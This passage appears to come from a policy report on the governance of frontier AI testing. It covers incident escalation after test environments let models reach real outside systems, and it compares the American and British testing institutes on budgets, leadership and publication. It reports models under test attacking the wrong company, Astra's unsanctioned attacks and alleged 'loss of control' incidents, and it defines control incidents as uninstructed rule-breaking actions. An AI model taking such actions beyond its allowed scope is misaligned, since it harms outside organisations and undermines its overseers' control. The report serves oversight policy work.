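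Sharing a contractor also helped the warning reach the other developers. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, OpenAI heard two days later, and Irregular says it had told the remaining developers by the end of the month. With separate contractors, each developer might have waited for a rival's public announcement before looking for the problem. Even so, Irregular and four of the world's best-equipped developers had all missed the open connection since at least the spring.

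Part of the reason was that nobody was clearly responsible for checking that the test environment was isolated. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. A source told Sabin (2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*) that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A lead could have assigned the job, but it would have had to insist on a real check, such as trying to reach an outside website from the test machine before every run. A form asking whether the environment was isolated would have been useless, because everyone would have answered yes.

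A careless lead could also have made the accident worse by requiring all six main American developers to use Irregular's environment, since the mistake could then have affected two more of them. A common test should therefore start with one developer's model. Somebody who didn't build the environment should read the first transcripts and network records before the other developers begin.

The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that evaluators record the exact set-up of every run so they can later tell each client whether a newly discovered fault affected its tests.

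The British institute's accident shows that making a government body the lead would not have removed the risk. The institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its tests. It resumed most of its testing about two months later, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A lead that runs tests may have to report an accident of its own, so the mandate should name another body to investigate in that case.

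### What has to be reported

In October 2026 the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice on such accidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It covers coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and disclosing incidents to the public. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break the operator's rules or safeguards.

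This definition leaves some room for argument about whether it covers the Irregular cases. Irregular had told the models to break into a company, and they broke into the wrong one. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies list exploiting a weakness introduced by human error as an example of a control incident, so these cases probably count. A mandate could avoid the argument by requiring a report whenever a model under test reaches an outside system without permission, whatever the cause.

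According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also ask companies to tell CAISSI and the NSA about near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become control incidents. OpenAI's June alert would be a good example. A company may hesitate to volunteer such reports if a prosecutor could use them. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The allegations are unproven, but they give every developer's lawyers a reason for caution. Near-miss reports should therefore get the same legal protection as the engineers' candid remarks to the lead.

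### An escalation table

The deadlines below are judgements about what is practical, and the 2026 accidents provide a rough check on them. A 24-hour deadline for telling affected organisations would have required Anthropic to notify them three days sooner than it did. A 14-day deadline for telling the public would have made Google's incident public in mid-August instead of mid-September.

| | Disagreement over a result | Serious danger found | Test reaches a real outsider |
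|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | A written objection with reasons | A repeat confirms the result, or 24 hours pass without one | The first credible sign, before anyone knows the cause |
| First step | The lead accepts or rejects the objection within 1 working day | The evaluator secures the records | Whoever is running the test stops it within an hour and keeps the records |
| Developer and lead | Both receive the objection the same day | Same day | Same day |
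| Affected organisations | None | Customers, if the model is on sale and they need to act | Within 24 hours |
| Government | Receives the final ruling | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Other developers | Not told | Within 5 working days, with a safe way to test for the weakness | Within 2 working days if they use the same evaluator or software |
| Public | Both scores and the reasons, in the final report | On the release date, or within 90 days if the model is on sale | Within 14 days, even if the investigation continues |
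| Pause | The lead can ask the developer to delay release until the panel rules | The lead can ask for up to 10 working days | Automatic for every test using the same set-up |
| Who decides how it ends | A panel of three, within 5 working days | The developer, in writing, or a regulator where the law allows | The evaluator restarts only after an outsider has checked the repair |

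## Judging whether a designated lead works: the American and British institutes

A lead coordinator can have a clear mandate, honest evaluators and a plan for accidents and still not affect which models are released or how safe they are. Two government institutes have tested frontier models for long enough to check whether they have had an effect. The American one, now called CAISI, has the broader formal mandate, but the British AI Security Institute has the better public record.

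### Eight signs to check

| Sign | What to count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Models received before release | The share of each developer's new frontier models | A total means little without the number that came out untested |
| Time allowed | Working days between access and release | The developer may change the model after the test |
| Findings that changed something | Fixes, new safeguards or government decisions that followed a test | Developers choose which findings to credit |
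| Results published | Reports a year, and whose models they cover | The reports may avoid the most important developers |
| Budget | Money the lead can rely on each year | Loans and one-off grants run out |
| Staff | Technical staff, and how many leave | One specialist may be the only person who can run a test |
| Stable leadership | How long each director served, and why each left | A director may last by annoying nobody |
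| Decisions taken without the lead | Restrictions or approvals made before the lead gave its view | Rejecting advice is different from never asking for it |

None of these signs is much use alone. In its first year, the Model Testing Desk might receive six of its developers' eight new models and have 12 working days with each. In its second year, it might receive all eight new models but have only three days with each. Its access would have risen from 75% to 100%, while its total testing time fell from 72 days to 24.

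The last sign also depends on written records. A minister who reads the lead's advice and rejects it has still used the lead properly, but outsiders can distinguish this from a decision made without the lead only if the advice is in writing and somebody eventually publishes its date.

### The American institute's record in documents

The Biden administration set up the American institute, which made its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. Under the mandate NIST now publishes, the institute is to serve as the industry's point of contact, look for backdoors in foreign models, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. That last task fits badly with testing, because a harsh report on an American model could help a foreign government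 argue for regulating it.

In May 2026, the American institute announced agreements with three more developers, having already renegotiated its first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk reports that by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, which is about two a month if it began in August 2024. But this is the institute's own count, and it combines tests before and after release. It also leaves out how many models were released untested and how many tests led to a change.

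The agreements let the institute test models in classified settings and with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. It appears to have had this kind of access to models from at least two developers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the Chinese model with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The American models ran without their system-level safeguards, the protections that a developer adds around a model, for the capability tests. On a test of turning known flaws in Chrome into attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

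The institute's work has also changed at least one product. In 2025 it reported two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed both within one business day. A single well-documented fix is better evidence of usefulness than a count of 40 tests, but this one is more than a year old.

### Whether the institute stopped publishing

In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing assessments of models while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. The claim comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times also published as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In reply, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

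The American institute has published at least two assessments since June, so Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* was too broad about that period when it reported in November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, nine days after completing it. On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), which they updated on 12 August.

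The Kimi K3 study was quick and useful. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had released the model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July, so the study gave companies a few days' warning. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a practice company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the strongest models tested earlier. The institutes noted that the practice network had no active defenders.

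The halt was therefore short, or it had exceptions. Both July reports were about Chinese models, so foreign models may have been the exception. But the American institute seems to have stopped issuing separate reports on American models well before June 2026. NIST's list of its work up to early June includes two joint pre-release tests with the British institute, both from before the American institute became CAISI in 2025. The model assessments listed after that change are about DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Since then, readers have learned about American models mainly from comparisons in reports on Chinese ones.

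The Associated Press's description fits the months after August better. In late November, NIST was still featuring the GLM-5.2 assessment on the institute's page, and no newer model assessment appears to be public. NIST and two other agencies issued advice on accidents in October, but it contained no test results.

### The parts that rest on unnamed officials

The Commerce Department removed the description of the May agreements from its website, according to Transformer's July 2026 analysis *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Wall Street Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered the removal. The agreements may well continue, but outsiders now have to rely on press reports to learn the terms.

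Several news organisations reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had to leave as director of the American institute in April within days of starting (four days, according to Transformer). The reason is less well established. Some unnamed officials believed the White House removed him because of its quarrel with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

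While Fall was still director, the government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about this in August, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. MeriTalk describes an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic may have had to switch the models off for everyone if it could not tell which customers were foreign. That would explain why De Mooy described a shutdown.

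Transformer reports that the institute seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. But the decision came mainly from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. When Anthropic wanted its models back, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff pressured the Commerce Department to work with the company. If this account is right, the institute was neither the main adviser nor the main point of contact when it mattered most.

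In October the administration reportedly planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says they would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The former officials who told the Associated Press about informal reporting to the White House in November may have been describing the same arrangement.

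The Reuters story also cites a senior Commerce official who said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the institute six months earlier, around April. If that is true, Cairncross was already helping to run the institute when he reportedly stopped its publications in June. The order would then look less like outside interference, but it would be just as bad for readers who wanted to see the results.

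### The British institute by the same signs

The British institute also depends on developers for access, which is why it could test GPT-6 Astra before release but not Claude Mythos 5.1. Neither institute appears to regularly publish how many models it received and how many days it had with each, so outsiders cannot properly compare the institutes on these two most basic measures.

Transformer reports that the system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with their models) for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. There were clearly flaws to find in both cases, so the lack of any credited to the American institute counts against it.

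If two cards credit the American institute with no such flaws, the strength of that evidence depends on how many findings developers leave out. A good tester might find such flaws in 60% of models, and a poor one in 10%. If developers credited every finding, the good tester would go unmentioned in both cards 16% of the time, and the poor tester 81% of the time. If developers credited only half of the findings, perhaps because some were classified, the figures would be 49% and 90%. Two cards would then be weak evidence about which kind of tester the American institute is.

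Earlier credits were less one-sided. In 2025, OpenAI described the ChatGPT Agent flaws and also reported that the British institute had submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which led to fixes. That September, Anthropic credited testers from both institutes with finding weaknesses in the filters that block dangerous requests.

The British institute is clearly ahead of the American one on publication. In August 2026 it disclosed its own testing accident, and in September it published its findings on unsanctioned attacks by OpenAI's Astra. Because it has published bad news about both itself and a major developer, readers have some reason to believe its good news.

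The British institute's leadership has been steadier than the American institute's, but not perfectly stable. The institute got an interim director in September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Transformer credits it with more influence across government than its American counterpart, partly because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But Transformer was arguing for a stronger American institute, so it had a reason to stress the contrast.

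Britain has no obvious equivalent of the restriction on Anthropic's models. That could mean ministers listen to their institute, or just that they have not had to make such a decision in public.

### Six times the budget, or eight

Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American institute's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The figures differ mainly because the two outlets counted different American funding.

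The American institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press used this figure. Transformer put the total at $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the institute is spreading over two years.

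The British institute's £66 million is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is 5.9 times the $15 million the American institute can spend this year and 8.8 times the $10 million it can rely on after the loan ends. The Associated Press's "about eight" is slightly low for the second ratio, unless it used another British figure or exchange rate.

Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American one. It has almost six times the money, so it can spend up to about twice as much per employee. This matters because testers need a lot of computing time and could earn more at a developer.

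### Why the two records differ

Money explains some of the difference. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the American institute could "certainly benefit from more resources", and that the government struggles to recruit people who can test models. A small team can examine fewer models and will find fewer flaws. But when the institute lost its director and its public reports, its regular budget had not changed for three years, and the loan had increased what it could spend. Lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for what went wrong in 2026.

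A lack of skill is not a convincing explanation either. Transformer reports that many people consider the American institute's technical staff among the best in Washington, and the ChatGPT Agent attack was difficult. Recent departures may have weakened the team, though.

Neither institute has any legal power over developers. The British institute's record shows that a testing body can be useful without it. But a government can easily sideline an office that exists only because a minister created it. For example, Lutnick could change the American institute's name and purpose without asking Congress.

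The effect of an institute's place in government is harder to judge. Two layers of management, at NIST and the Commerce Department, separate the American institute from the cabinet. The department's job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning about a profitable model. But the British institute was in the science department, which also wants technology companies to grow, for most of its existence. It moved to the centre of government only in July 2026, so the move can't explain most of its record.

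Politics best explains the American institute's setbacks. The director's removal, the missing announcement and the order to stop publishing all came between April and June, without any change in the law. The British institute has been more stable. A Conservative government founded its predecessor in 2023, and Labour kept the institute and changed its name from "Safety" to "Security".

Comparing two institutes that differ in at least five ways can't show how much each difference matters. The United States is also home to most of the leading developers, so its government faces decisions that Britain's does not. British ministers might have overruled their institute if OpenAI and Anthropic had been based in London. The comparison also can't prove that either institute made models safer overall, because nobody knows which flaws the developers would have found and fixed anyway.

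### The case for moving closer to the White House

An institute near the president could have more influence than one deep inside the Commerce Department. White House officials and cabinet members made the important decisions about Anthropic's models, and staff working beside them could have explained the test results in person. Reuters reported that a White House official told The Information that trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for such a move. Supporters told the Associated Press that the institute could gain prominence and perhaps more money.

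It might reduce duplication too. Some officials complained to the Wall Street Journal that the June executive order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. If the same people managed both, a developer might have to submit its model only once.

The British example partly supports this argument, since Leung can advise the prime minister while her institute still publishes unfavourable results. The danger comes when the people who hear the advice also control what the public sees. Critics fear that officials could change or tone down the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, adds that the administration's focus on national security leaves out harms to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

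The institute could send its staff to the White House to explain results while leaving the decision to publish with NIST. A fair test of the arrangement would be whether the institute publishes a critical report on an American model in the year after the move. If it publishes reports only on Chinese models, the critics will have a stronger case, although classified work could partly explain the lack of reports on American ones.

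### The bills in Congress

Congress has never passed a law establishing the American institute. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would establish it in law. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the institute from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Transformer reports that it would also move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the organisations that audit developers.

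The draft lost support among Democrats because its most controversial part would stop states from regulating how developers build frontier models. Its drafters split it into smaller bills, one of which, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the institute a basis in law. The House science committee approved that bill on 25 June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

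That bill would authorise only $20 million a year, less than a quarter of the British institute's funding. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what the institute would need. Transformer's sources instead blamed a procedural rule that capped the amount at $20 million. Both explanations could be true. The $20 million would also be only a ceiling, because Congress authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another.

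By mid-September none of the smaller bills had reached a vote of the full House. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. It had not yet had a hearing.

A law would make it harder for an administration to close the institute or change its purpose, and more secure jobs might attract better staff. But a law that only listed the institute's present tasks would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. The president could still remove a director after four days, and officials could still stop a report.

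Congress could address this by giving the director a fixed term, though the courts may limit how far it can restrict the president's power to dismiss officials. It could also require the institute to publish an unclassified summary of each assessment within about 60 days. Before any department restricted a model, the institute could have 48 hours to advise it in writing, with a later deadline for publishing the advice in emergencies. The department could still ignore the advice, but it would have to do so on the record.

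The committee's bill calls for a study of whether the institute should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets, which would help with testing. But the institute has already changed managers and names repeatedly, and another move would mean new managers and possibly a fourth name.
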